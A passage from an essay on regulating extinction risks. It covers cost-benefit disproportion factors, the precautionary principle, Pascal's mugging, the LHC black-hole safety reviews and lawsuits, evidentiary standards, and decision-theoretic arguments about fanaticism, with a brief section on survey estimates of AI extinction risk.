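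| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

On its own, averting either catastrophe is worth 40 per cent of consumption, since people could pay that much and be no worse off than if they had done nothing. It costs 35 per cent, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. Yet the best policy is to avert exactly one. After that, people no longer expect the future to be so poor, and averting the other is worth only a third of the remaining consumption, slightly less than it costs.

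Each project can be small. In Martin and Pindyck's fuller model, catastrophes strike at random and can recur. Suppose there are many small ones, and averting each is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent. With the same assumption about how much losses hurt, society should avert about 17 of them, which would take 23 per cent of consumption. If there were 200 and society averted them all, it would keep less than 5 per cent of its consumption and be worse off than if it had averted none.

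A regulator can't solve this just by choosing the best project first and then looking for the next best. Martin and Pindyck give an example with one large project, which is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it, and two smaller projects, each worth three-eighths and costing a fifth. If society could choose only one project, it should choose the large one, but the best combination is the two smaller ones alone.

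Unlike the gross disproportion test, which can require projects whose costs exceed their benefits, their rule requires the benefit of a second project to exceed its cost by a margin once society has decided to avert a first catastrophe. The margin grows with the benefit of the first project. A disproportion factor of 10 may therefore be reasonable for a single valve at a chemical plant but far too high for the last of fifty national programmes. The result depends on how much more a loss hurts people who are already poor. If losing a given share of consumption hurts rich and poor equally, Martin and Pindyck find that the simple test works and each project can be judged separately.

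Their catastrophes reduce consumption but leave people alive, so not all of this applies to extinction. Suppose humanity faces two independent extinction risks, each with a probability of 10 per cent. Blocking one raises the chance of survival from 81 to 90 per cent, and then blocking the other raises it from 90 to 100 per cent. The second safeguard is worth slightly more because humanity is more likely to be around to benefit from it.

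The part of the result about cost still applies. People who have given up a third of their income for one safeguard will find it harder to give up a third of the rest. They will also pay less for small reductions in their own risk of death, so a V based on what people will pay should fall as spending rises. The break-even probability then goes up, and the regulator eventually stops requiring new safeguards. Most of the exhaustion that a finite factor causes seems to come from using the same V for the thousandth safeguard as for the first. An infinite V stays infinite however poor people become, so recalculating it doesn't help.

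### When the safeguard is also a danger

Some safeguards against extinction could themselves cause it. A laboratory that collects viruses to develop vaccines might let one escape. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. The Australian Treasury lecture describes a model by economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which technological development directly raises the risk of catastrophe but also supplies the resources and tools for protection. In that model, both speeding up and slowing down development could be dangerous.

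Suppose safeguard A is a vaccine laboratory of this kind. It removes 10⁻⁵ of extinction risk by blocking one pathway, but the chance of an escape adds 10⁻⁶. A rule against permitting anything that adds to the risk of extinction forbids A, while a rule to adopt every safeguard that blocks a pathway to extinction requires it. People who think that no cost can justify a risk of extinction might accept both rules without noticing that they conflict here.

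The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this argument against the precautionary principle in general, most fully in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). In its strong form, the principle requires governments to regulate anything that might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is weak and regulation is expensive. Sunstein objects that regulation creates dangers too. If a government keeps a new drug off the market until it is sure the drug is safe, it protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. If it bans nuclear power, people may burn more coal. The strong principle therefore forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between. Sunstein thinks people find the principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. The overlooked risks are typically familiar or hard to picture.

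In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court rejected a demand for complete safety on similar grounds. The case concerned a prototype fast breeder reactor, a type of nuclear plant that produces plutonium. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the reactor's licence revoked, and a lower court asked whether parliament should have set more specific criteria for such reactors. The constitutional court upheld the existing statute. It accepted that the authorities could license a reactor even if they couldn't exclude future damage "with absolute certainty". It reasoned that demanding such certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge, and that the state could then hardly license any technology. But the court also said that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and that the more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability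 must be.

This is close to the third reading of "no upper limit", because the standard keeps rising with the severity of the harm but never demands a probability of zero. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) kept to that approach when a woman feared that experiments at the physics laboratory CERN would destroy the Earth. It held that nobody has a right to have every conceivable risk excluded, although a disaster on that scale must be "practically excluded". German law has no authority over the British test, and the court was deciding how improbable an accident must be, not how much anyone should pay to make it less probable. Its reasoning counts against a rule that forbids any activity with some chance of causing extinction, but has less force against one that only requires very expensive safeguards.

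### Replies to the contradiction

Taleb and his colleagues avoid much of Sunstein's argument by applying their principle only to ruin. They answer the complaint that their logic would forbid crossing the road by saying that a pedestrian's death is a local harm, so the principle doesn't apply and ordinary caution is enough. The same answer works for many of Sunstein's cases. A patient who goes without a new drug may die, but the principle doesn't apply because that death doesn't threaten humanity.

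That helps only if just one of the options carries a risk of ruin. In the case of safeguard A, both the virus it protects against and the virus it might release could cause extinction. An unlimited factor makes such cases more common because it counts any probability above zero. Almost every large project has a remote chance of making extinction more likely, if only by taking scientists away from other work. Taleb and colleagues' restriction to "genuine" risks excludes most of these possibilities, but an unlimited factor on its own has no such restriction.

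The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more general remedy in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He notes that versions of the principle differ in how serious a harm must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what action they then recommend. Steel requires each version to be consistent, meaning that it may not recommend a precaution it would also forbid. Suppose a regulator acts only on dangers for which there is a scientifically plausible mechanism. If scientists can explain how the virus might spread, but the claim that the laboratory could release a worse one is pure speculation, the regulator may build the laboratory. If there is good evidence for both dangers, this version can't justify the laboratory, and the regulator must find another version that treats the two dangers differently or decide on other grounds.

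Steel's consistency requirement shows that the problem lies in how people formulate precautionary rules, and that they can formulate them better. A rule that requires action on any chance of extinction, however small or poorly evidenced, will almost always fail the requirement, because almost every precaution carries some such chance itself. To pass, the unlimited factor needs some standard of evidence. Even then, every safeguard on a list could pass and the whole list could still cost more than the world produces. Steel also wants regulators to prefer the less costly of two consistent precautions, but this doesn't limit how many precautions they must take.

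The simplest way to remove the contradiction is for the regulator to add up the extinction risk from every pathway under each option and choose the option with the lowest total, rather than ask whether an option creates any such risk. Safeguard A removes 10⁻⁵ and adds 10⁻⁶, so it lowers the total by 9 × 10⁻⁶ and the regulator should adopt it. If the chance of an escape were 2 × 10⁻⁵, A would raise the total by 10⁻⁵, and the regulator should refuse it even if it were free. In any finite list of options, at least one has the lowest total, so this rule always permits something.

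If V is infinite, the regulator must combine the probabilities before multiplying by V, because an infinite benefit minus an infinite cost is undefined. Lexical priority avoids this problem.

The totals may be difficult to work out. A company that gives up an activity because it can't afford the safeguards will lower the risk of extinction only if nobody replaces the activity with something more dangerous. For safeguards with very small effects, it may be impossible to tell whether the total risk goes up or down. E's proponents claim that it removes 10⁻¹² of risk. If building it has even a 1 in a trillion chance of unexpectedly causing extinction, that benefit is gone, and nobody can measure probabilities that small. A regulator with a finite D × V can reject E for costing too much without settling the question. If the factor is infinite, the decision depends entirely on whether the net effect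 is slightly above or below zero.

Comparing totals limits the problem of exhaustion but doesn't solve it. A society that spent everything on safeguards would lose the farms, hospitals and universities that might help it survive a disaster. Past a certain point, raising taxes further would add more risk than the next safeguard removed, so the regulator would stop.

But this rule values people's standard of living only as a means to survival. The government might reverse some of the cuts to medical care that Shulman and Thornley list, because a healthy population is probably more resilient. It would have much less reason to restore the money for parks, art and sport. If closing every theatre in the country would save $1 billion without affecting the risk of extinction, and E really does reduce that risk by 10⁻¹², the government would have to close the theatres and buy E.

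## Improbable claims, Pascal's mugging and the demand for evidence

A regulator with an unlimited factor must buy safeguard E, even though the only evidence that it removes any risk is its proponents' word. The critics' third objection is that anyone could exploit such a regulator by making a frightening enough claim. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts a concession by claiming stakes so large that they outweigh the claim's tiny probability.

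### The mugger's arithmetic

The name comes from a blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. Even 3^^^3, which is far smaller, is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion layers tall, yet either number can be written in a few characters. Solomonoff induction, one standard way of assigning probabilities, gives higher probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Adding another arrow barely lengthens the description, so the number of victims grows much faster than the probability shrinks, and the expected loss from refusing to pay becomes enormous.

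Yudkowsky was sure he wouldn't pay, but he couldn't say which rule of reasoning a person who paid would break. He wondered whether he simply had an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments "anyone could make".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times the money the next day. Pascal thinks there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep a promise to repay ten times the money, so the mugger offers 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly replies that he is much less likely to keep a promise that large. The mugger then says that he has magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he both has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him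 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days and the contents of the wallet are worth only one to Pascal, so he hands it over.

Pascal at first defended himself well by lowering the probability he assigned to the mugger's promise as the promised reward grew. He lost this defence when he agreed to a single probability for promises of every size, because the mugger could then name a reward large enough to outweigh it. The mugger also insists that his powers are finite, so nobody can escape by pointing to the paradoxes of infinite value. The mugging works on anyone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on how good an outcome can be.

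The mugging also works without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger is a stranger in a pub who wants a pint. The paper replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday actions might, with a minute probability, affect what happens to humanity. This version is closer to the regulator's situation, where the claims are about viruses, asteroids or computer systems, all of which exist.

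### When the victim is a regulator

Suppose someone tells a regulator that a new kind of industrial software could set off a chain of events ending in human extinction, and that a $1 billion monitoring system would prevent it. The regulator thinks this is nonsense, but it can't reasonably give the claim a probability of exactly zero, because under the ordinary rules for revising probabilities, no later evidence could raise a probability of zero. So it has to allow a minute chance that the claim is true and that the system would help. If D × V is infinite, the system's expected benefit is infinite too, and the regulator must require it. The claimant doesn't have to offer any evidence, because *Edwards* puts the burden of proof on the other side.

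Unlike Bostrom's mugger, the claimant doesn't have to invent the stakes, because everyone already agrees that extinction would be terrible. The claimant only needs the regulator to concede that the probability of extinction is above zero.

A finite factor helps, but less than it seems to. With D at 10, E falls short of its break-even probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 800 million, because its proponents claim only 10⁻¹². If they learn the break-even probability, they can raise their claim to 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the regulator cannot show that this is too high. An event with an annual probability of 1 in 800 million happens on average once in 800 million years, so past experience can't settle which of the two claims is right. Expert judgement can't either, since hardly anyone can tell a one in a billion chance from a one in a trillion chance by thinking about it.

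Such claims are very easy to make. They could come from the company that sells the monitoring system, a rival that wants the software kept off the market, or a litigant who dislikes the whole industry. Some of these people will be sincere. An article in Physics World argues that people who appeal to "unknown unknowns" often have no real interest in public safety. It gives the hypothetical example of someone concocting a theory on which poetry and painting have a non-zero probability of driving people to mass murder. The maker of the software could also respond by claiming that the monitoring system itself might cause extinction.

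One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that such possibilities cancel out, because paying the mugger is as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than they would by chance, so paying is slightly more likely to prevent the deaths. An unlimited factor makes even this small difference decisive, though it would be negligible with ordinary stakes.

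### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Physicists, governments and courts have already dealt with a claim of this kind. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. People feared that the collisions might form a black hole that swallowed the Earth, tip empty space into a lower energy state that would spread outwards and destroy everything, or create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that converts any ordinary matter it touches into strange matter. The laboratory's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found no reason to delay.

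Most of the later argument was about black holes and a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the legal scholar Eric Johnson traces how the case for the LHC's safety changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists widely accept but have never observed. The next year, a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation cast doubt on it. CERN then commissioned further work, which it published in 2008.

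The main argument in the 2008 review is simpler. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, many with more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun, and both still exist.

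However, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the LHC could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore add further arguments. The black holes should decay, by Hawking radiation or back into the particles that made them. If they didn't decay, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would already have stopped and collected huge numbers of them. If they were both stable and neutral, then with seven or more dimensions they would grow too slowly to do any harm for billions of years. With only five or six, black holes made by cosmic rays would have visibly affected white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. The review concludes that there is "no basis for any conceivable threat". Johnson says that CERN had stopped relying on Hawking radiation by this point.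 More accurately, the review still appeals to it but no longer depends on it.

Johnson has a stronger complaint about who conducted the reviews and how they presented the results. Four of the five authors of the 2008 review worked in CERN's theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later told a magazine that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". CERN's chief science officer said that officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small. When the astronomer Martin Rees put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million, Ellis contacted him and obtained a statement from Rees that he had never made an estimate and didn't believe there was any risk.

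CERN's preference for not giving a number is understandable, because figures from two scientists who both thought the collider was safe could have led a regulator to opposite decisions. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* gives the machine's cost as $8 billion. If we treat that as the cost of abandoning it, the break-even probability is 10⁻⁸ with D at 10 and V at $80 quadrillion. Rees's upper limit of one in 50 million is 2 × 10⁻⁸, so a regulator who took it as an estimate would have had to stop the project. Michelangelo Mangano, another of the review's authors, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, although this was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. A regulator who used that figure would have ignored the risk at any finite factor in use.

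### The lawsuits

Opponents of the LHC went to court on both sides of the Atlantic. Zyga (2010) reports in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* that Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued CERN and several American agencies that had supported the collider. They filed the suit in March 2008, before the collider was switched on. That September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) because it had no jurisdiction over the collider.

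The Ninth Circuit, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), upheld the dismissal. A person who sues in an American federal court must show an injury, and the judges said that this takes "some credible threat of harm", which a speculative fear doesn't provide. Wagner complained that the American government hadn't prepared an environmental impact statement, but the judges also found that the United States was only an observer at CERN and couldn't have stopped the collider. They therefore didn't need to examine the physics, and their decision gives little guidance on how a court with power over the collider should have weighed the risk.

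The German litigation examined that question further. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to press CERN to limit the collider to energies older machines had already used, at least until experiments had refuted the warnings. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that a higher administrative court in Münster rejected her claim, and that a Swiss court had also turned her down. The German Federal Constitutional Court rejected her last appeal in the 2010 ruling discussed earlier.

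In that ruling, the court also explained when the state must respond to a warning. If experts seriously discuss a route to catastrophe or can't fully exclude one, the state must take precautions or stay out of the project. But the person giving the warning must first describe a coherent route from the experiment to the harm and engage with the evidence against it, even when the alleged harm is the destruction of the Earth. The woman had relied partly on ideas that, by her own account, nobody had published or even outlined. According to the court, accepting such warnings would let people stop any research project by tailoring a warning to it, and officials would have no way to tell relevant warnings from prophecies.

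This directly answers Pascal's mugging. The mugger relies on the size of the stakes to make up for a lack of evidence, which the court refused to allow.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

The court could rely on a strong scientific consensus, but it is unclear how much confidence a consensus should give us when the tolerable probability is below one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. The chance that the argument contains a mistake may be much larger than the calculated risk.

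They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. The probability of catastrophe is then

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

A safety report gives only P(X | A). Suppose it puts this at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term of the formula is then one in a million, so the overall probability is about a thousand times the reported one. If our regulator used the reported figure, a $1 billion measure that removed the risk would cost 12.5 times its benefit and fail at a disproportion factor of 10, but with a risk of one in a million the measure would pass, because its benefit would be 80 times its cost.

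An error rate of 1 in 1,000 isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may do better, but there was an error in the collider case too. One influential analysis put the risk of a dangerous strangelet below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of RHIC's operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, and it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this omission. Their corrected limit was 10⁻¹² per year.

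The correction happened to be reassuring, but it moved the figure across the regulator's threshold for requiring action. If we treat each limit as an estimate and use a disproportion factor of 10, a $1 billion measure to remove one year's strangelet risk would have been mandatory before the correction. After it, the measure's benefit would have been 1,250 times too small to make it mandatory.

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to the LHC by supposing that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance that the safety case is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. They thought that nobody had justified such a low figure, and that the 2008 review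 therefore shouldn't be treated as final.

The argument depends heavily on that probability, so a critic of Ord and colleagues should challenge it. If the safety argument fails, we go back to whatever we would have believed without it, which need not be that the collider is dangerous. Someone who already thinks that black holes of the required kind are very unlikely might put the probability at one in a million. The possibility of a flaw would then add 10⁻¹⁰ to the probability of disaster, or less than one expected death. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what the right value is. They also accept that independent arguments reduce the problem, since all of them would have to fail together, and they commend the black hole analysis for using several.

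The LHC has run at close to its full energy since 2015 without destroying the Earth, but this is limited evidence that it is safe. By one calculation that Johnson cites, a stable black hole in a world with one extra dimension would take 300,000 years to consume the planet.

This reasoning seems to help the mugger, who can always say that the regulator's grounds for dismissing him might be mistaken. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that it would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. The two possibilities don't balance when there is a plausible mechanism. Johnson makes a related point about a physicist who joked that the LHC had a minuscule chance of producing dragons that might eat us. Quantum mechanics gives almost anything some chance of happening,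 but the collider's critics relied instead on published theories about this machine in particular.

### Is extinction by AI too improbable to matter?

People who worry about AI often reply that Pascal's mugging doesn't apply to their concerns. The philosopher Huw Price defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before we can ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he concedes that this principle could prohibit almost anything if the claimed disaster were big enough, and that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* similarly warns against using the term for every high-stakes case, since a mugging also requires a very small probability.

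The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It was 10 per cent when the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control advanced AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a probability of about 3 per cent for extinction by AI before 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave about 0.4 per cent. Even 0.4 per cent is three million times the break-even probability for a $1 billion safeguard.

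Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists, dispute that such numbers mean much. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as insurers do, or by deriving it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they predict an asteroid's path. Extinction by AI has no similar past events and no such theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement to rely on. A good record on elections or wars doesn't show that a person can judge a completely different kind of event. The survey itself also gives some reason for doubt, because the median probability was twice as high for extinction through losing control of AI as for extinction by AI from any cause. The first can't be more probable than the second, since losing control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction.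 Different respondents answered the two questions, but we still wouldn't expect this result if their opinions were stable.

This is a good objection to a policy that depends on whether the risk is 1 per cent or 10 per cent, but a much weaker one to taking the risk seriously. An estimate too unreliable to show that the risk is 5 per cent is also too unreliable to show that it is below one in a billion. Dismissing the risk as a mugging requires extreme confidence that it is tiny, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't express. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile over a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. Safeguards A and B are policies of this kind. B would still pass at a factor of 1 if its Δp were 800 times smaller than estimated.

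Price's reply therefore succeeds for AI risk as a whole, but not for each particular pathway by which AI might kill everyone. The survey respondents' 5 per cent covers all the pathways together, and a pathway that nobody has thought about carefully may account for almost none of it. Someone who proposes a safeguard against such a pathway can't justify it by citing the 5 per cent.

A high baseline risk can make the mugger's job easier. If the baseline is 5 per cent, a $1 billion measure reaches the break-even probability at D = 10 by removing one forty-millionth of that risk. The proponents of E no longer need to appeal to magic or exotic physics. They can say that everybody accepts the danger, and then ask whether the regulator is sure that their measure wouldn't remove even a forty-millionth of it. Nearly all measures with any connection to AI would pass that test, including many that do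 nothing useful.

### Requiring evidence before the calculation starts

The obvious fix is to require claimants to give evidence for their pathway before anyone multiplies its probability by D × V. British safety law already has such a requirement. In *R v Porter* (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a headmaster after a three-year-old pupil jumped from playground steps, hurt his head and later died. The court held that the prosecution must prove a real risk rather than a fanciful or hypothetical one, and it treated the absence of earlier accidents as relevant though not decisive. Whether a further precaution was reasonably practicable matters only if there was a real risk.

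Looking at the record of earlier accidents works well for judging the risk from playground steps, because children use them every day. For extinction, that record is always empty, so a court that gave it much weight would find every extinction risk fanciful.

HSE's policy on precaution, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suits new hazards better. It calls for precaution when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote, and it accepts either empirical evidence or a "plausible causal hypothesis" as a good reason. Precautions can therefore be justified before any accident has happened, as long as someone can explain how one would happen. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material"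 risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

These wordings would all exclude a claim without any mechanism, but they could differ on a claim with a respectable mechanism and a probability of one in a trillion. Such a claim might satisfy HSE's condition, which allows for remote likelihoods, but would probably not count as material in California. Reasonable officials could also disagree about whether danger from LHC black holes is a plausible hypothesis. Theorists had published a way for the collider to make them, but they would be dangerous only if several accepted principles of physics were wrong at once.

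In the example, an evidence requirement removes E if its proponents can offer only a number. It also removes the hundred thousand similar safeguards that would have exhausted the world's output, as long as they are equally baseless. But the requirement only controls which claims enter the calculation. If E's proponents find a scientist who can describe a plausible mechanism, E enters the calculation, and an unlimited factor makes it mandatory however small its effect. Regulators would also face pressure over which claims to admit, since a vendor with a billion dollars at stake can afford to pay for a plausible hypothesis.

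The people best qualified to judge what is plausible may have a stake in the answer. Johnson thinks that courts can allow for this without settling the science. They can ask who made the safety assessment, whose careers depend on it and how much room its reasoning leaves for wishful judgement, since a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for bias than a very simple argument. Asking the same questions would expose many muggers. But the answers show only how far to trust the people making a claim, so they can raise or lower confidence in it without showing that it is false.

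### Shrinking unsupported estimates

A regulator could also admit every claim but give the unsupported ones much less weight. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in a 2011 essay, *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally*. If we already know roughly how effective most projects are, and a rough estimate puts a new one far above them, he argued, the most likely explanation is that the estimate is wrong. He concluded that we should adjust the estimate towards what we expected beforehand, and by more if it is less reliable.

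The simplest version uses two bell curves, one for the effects of safeguards and one for the errors in estimating them. Suppose that the effects of safeguards at a given price are centred on zero, because some do harm, with a typical spread of 1 unit. If an estimate of x units has a typical error of e units, the best guess is x ÷ (1 + e²). When the error is always as large as the estimate, as is roughly true of a made-up number, a claim of 1 unit shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Past a certain point, exaggerating a claim makes it less persuasive, which restores the defence that Bostrom's Pascal gave up and removes the mugger's incentive to raise his offer.

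The result depends on the shape of the curves. Under a bell curve, very large effects are almost impossible before any evidence is considered. Safeguard A is thousands of times more effective per dollar than C. If a few safeguards really do exceed the rest by that much, the regulator should shrink large claims less.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested another reason for scepticism in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. A random person who claims to control the fate of a vast number of people is unlikely to really control it, even if it is not so improbable that those people are in danger. A crude version of this argument gives a stranger a 1 in 8 billion chance of controlling whether the 8 billion people alive survive. The expected loss from ignoring the stranger is then one life, valued at $10 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the regulator would spend at most $100 million, so it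 would refuse a demand for $1 billion. Adding more potential victims doesn't help the stranger, because the chance that he controls their fate falls in proportion.

Yudkowsky later objected that a large enough penalty of this kind could stop us believing that somebody was able to affect vast numbers of people, even when the evidence was overwhelming. With 8 billion people the problem is manageable, since ordinary evidence can overcome odds of 8 billion to one. The head of an asteroid defence programme or of a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses isn't a random stranger, and the regulator can check where such people work.

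Both methods give a regulator with a finite D × V a principled reason to refuse E even after its proponents have raised their claim to 2 × 10⁻⁹. Neither helps a regulator with an infinite factor, because a probability shrunk a trillionfold is still above zero and the expected benefit is still infinite. To refuse E, that regulator would have to set some small probabilities to exactly zero, which requires a probability floor and not just scepticism.

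### Dangers that come before the evidence

The worst weakness of any evidence requirement is that there may be little evidence of a real danger at first. In 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. As Ord and colleagues explain, the designers had overlooked a reaction, involving one form of lithium, that supplied most of the energy. Before the test, a critic who correctly feared a much larger explosion but didn't know about this reaction could not have offered a plausible causal hypothesis.

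The collider debate shows how quickly a claim's scientific standing can change. In 1999, someone who warned that the LHC might make black holes would have contradicted the physicists' official assurance. Two years later, a mechanism for making them was in the scientific literature. The black holes were probably never dangerous, but a regulator who rejected the warning in 1999 and never reconsidered it would have missed a hypothesis that CERN later spent years investigating.

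People who don't want to hear a warning can also demand too much evidence. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had predicted that cold weather would make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, and they argued for hours against launching. They had a mechanism and some data, but no large trials. NASA officials reacted with open contempt, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman consulted for the official inquiry estimated the rate at about 1 in 100. The warning would easily have met HSE's condition, so the failure lay with the people who applied the standard of proof.

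A regulator can reduce this danger by requiring less evidence for an investigation than for an expensive safeguard. A $1 million study of E's pathway costs a thousandth as much as E and might show whether E is worth anything. If the study finds a mechanism, the regulator can reconsider E with a better estimate of its Δp. CERN's reviews did something like this for black holes, though Johnson would have wanted more independent reviewers. The German court expected the state to use the available sources of knowledge to assess the risk, but held that it did not have to refute every warning by experiment.

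But investigations also cost money, and people can invent pathways faster than anyone can study them. A regulator with a finite factor can decline to investigate a claim when the study is unlikely to justify its cost. With an unlimited factor, the regulator must fund any study that has any chance of helping to prevent extinction. The mugger who can no longer demand $1 billion for E can therefore still demand $1 million to investigate it, and can make the same demand for each new pathway.

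## What decision theory says about avoiding fanaticism

A regulator could avoid Pascal's muggings by never giving up anything substantial for a tiny chance of preventing something enormous. Decision theorists have asked whether anyone can follow this policy consistently. They have found that avoiding fanaticism always requires giving up some other principle that seems obvious, but that accepting fanaticism also requires giving up principles that seem obvious.

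### A formal definition

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, divides fanaticism into a claim about gains and a claim about losses.

**Positive fanaticism: take any finite good x and any probability p above zero. Some finite good y is so large that a chance p of y is better than x for certain.**

**Negative fanaticism: take any finite loss x and any probability p above zero. Some finite loss y is so large that a chance p of y is worse than x for certain.**

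A regulator is mainly concerned with losses. Negative fanaticism means that for any safeguard that costs x and removes a risk p, some finite catastrophe would be bad enough to justify the cost. This is the weakest sense of "no upper limit", in which the disproportion factor keeps rising but is always finite, so it doesn't follow that extinction is bad enough to justify any particular safeguard.

Unlike someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad, a fanatic in this sense still cares how small the probability is, because a smaller chance requires a larger harm to make up for it. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call the view that any chance of an infinite gain is better than any guaranteed finite gain "infinity obsession". They imagine that our descendants are almost sure that infinite value is unachievable. If these people were infinity-obsessed,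 they would probably use nearly all their resources to look for a way to achieve it, even though they could have built an excellent but finite utopia instead.

Beckstead and Thomas also show that fanaticism leads to infinity obsession. If a small chance of a large enough finite loss is worse than paying x, the same chance of an infinite loss must be worse too. A regulator who lets the factor rise without limit and treats extinction as an infinite loss therefore cannot refuse safeguards against it.

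### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a person on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of only 0.999. That seems an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², or about 0.998, and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and cut the chance of success by 0.1 per cent. After 1,000 trades, the chance is about 37 per cent. After 50,000, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

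Each trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects implies at least one of three responses.

- **Recklessness** is accepting that the last ticket really is better than the first. It is nearly the same thing as positive fanaticism.
- **Timidity** is holding that at some point the trades stop being improvements. However strictly we define a "tiny" drop in probability, there is some reward and some probability at which no increase in the reward, however vast, could make up for a tiny drop.
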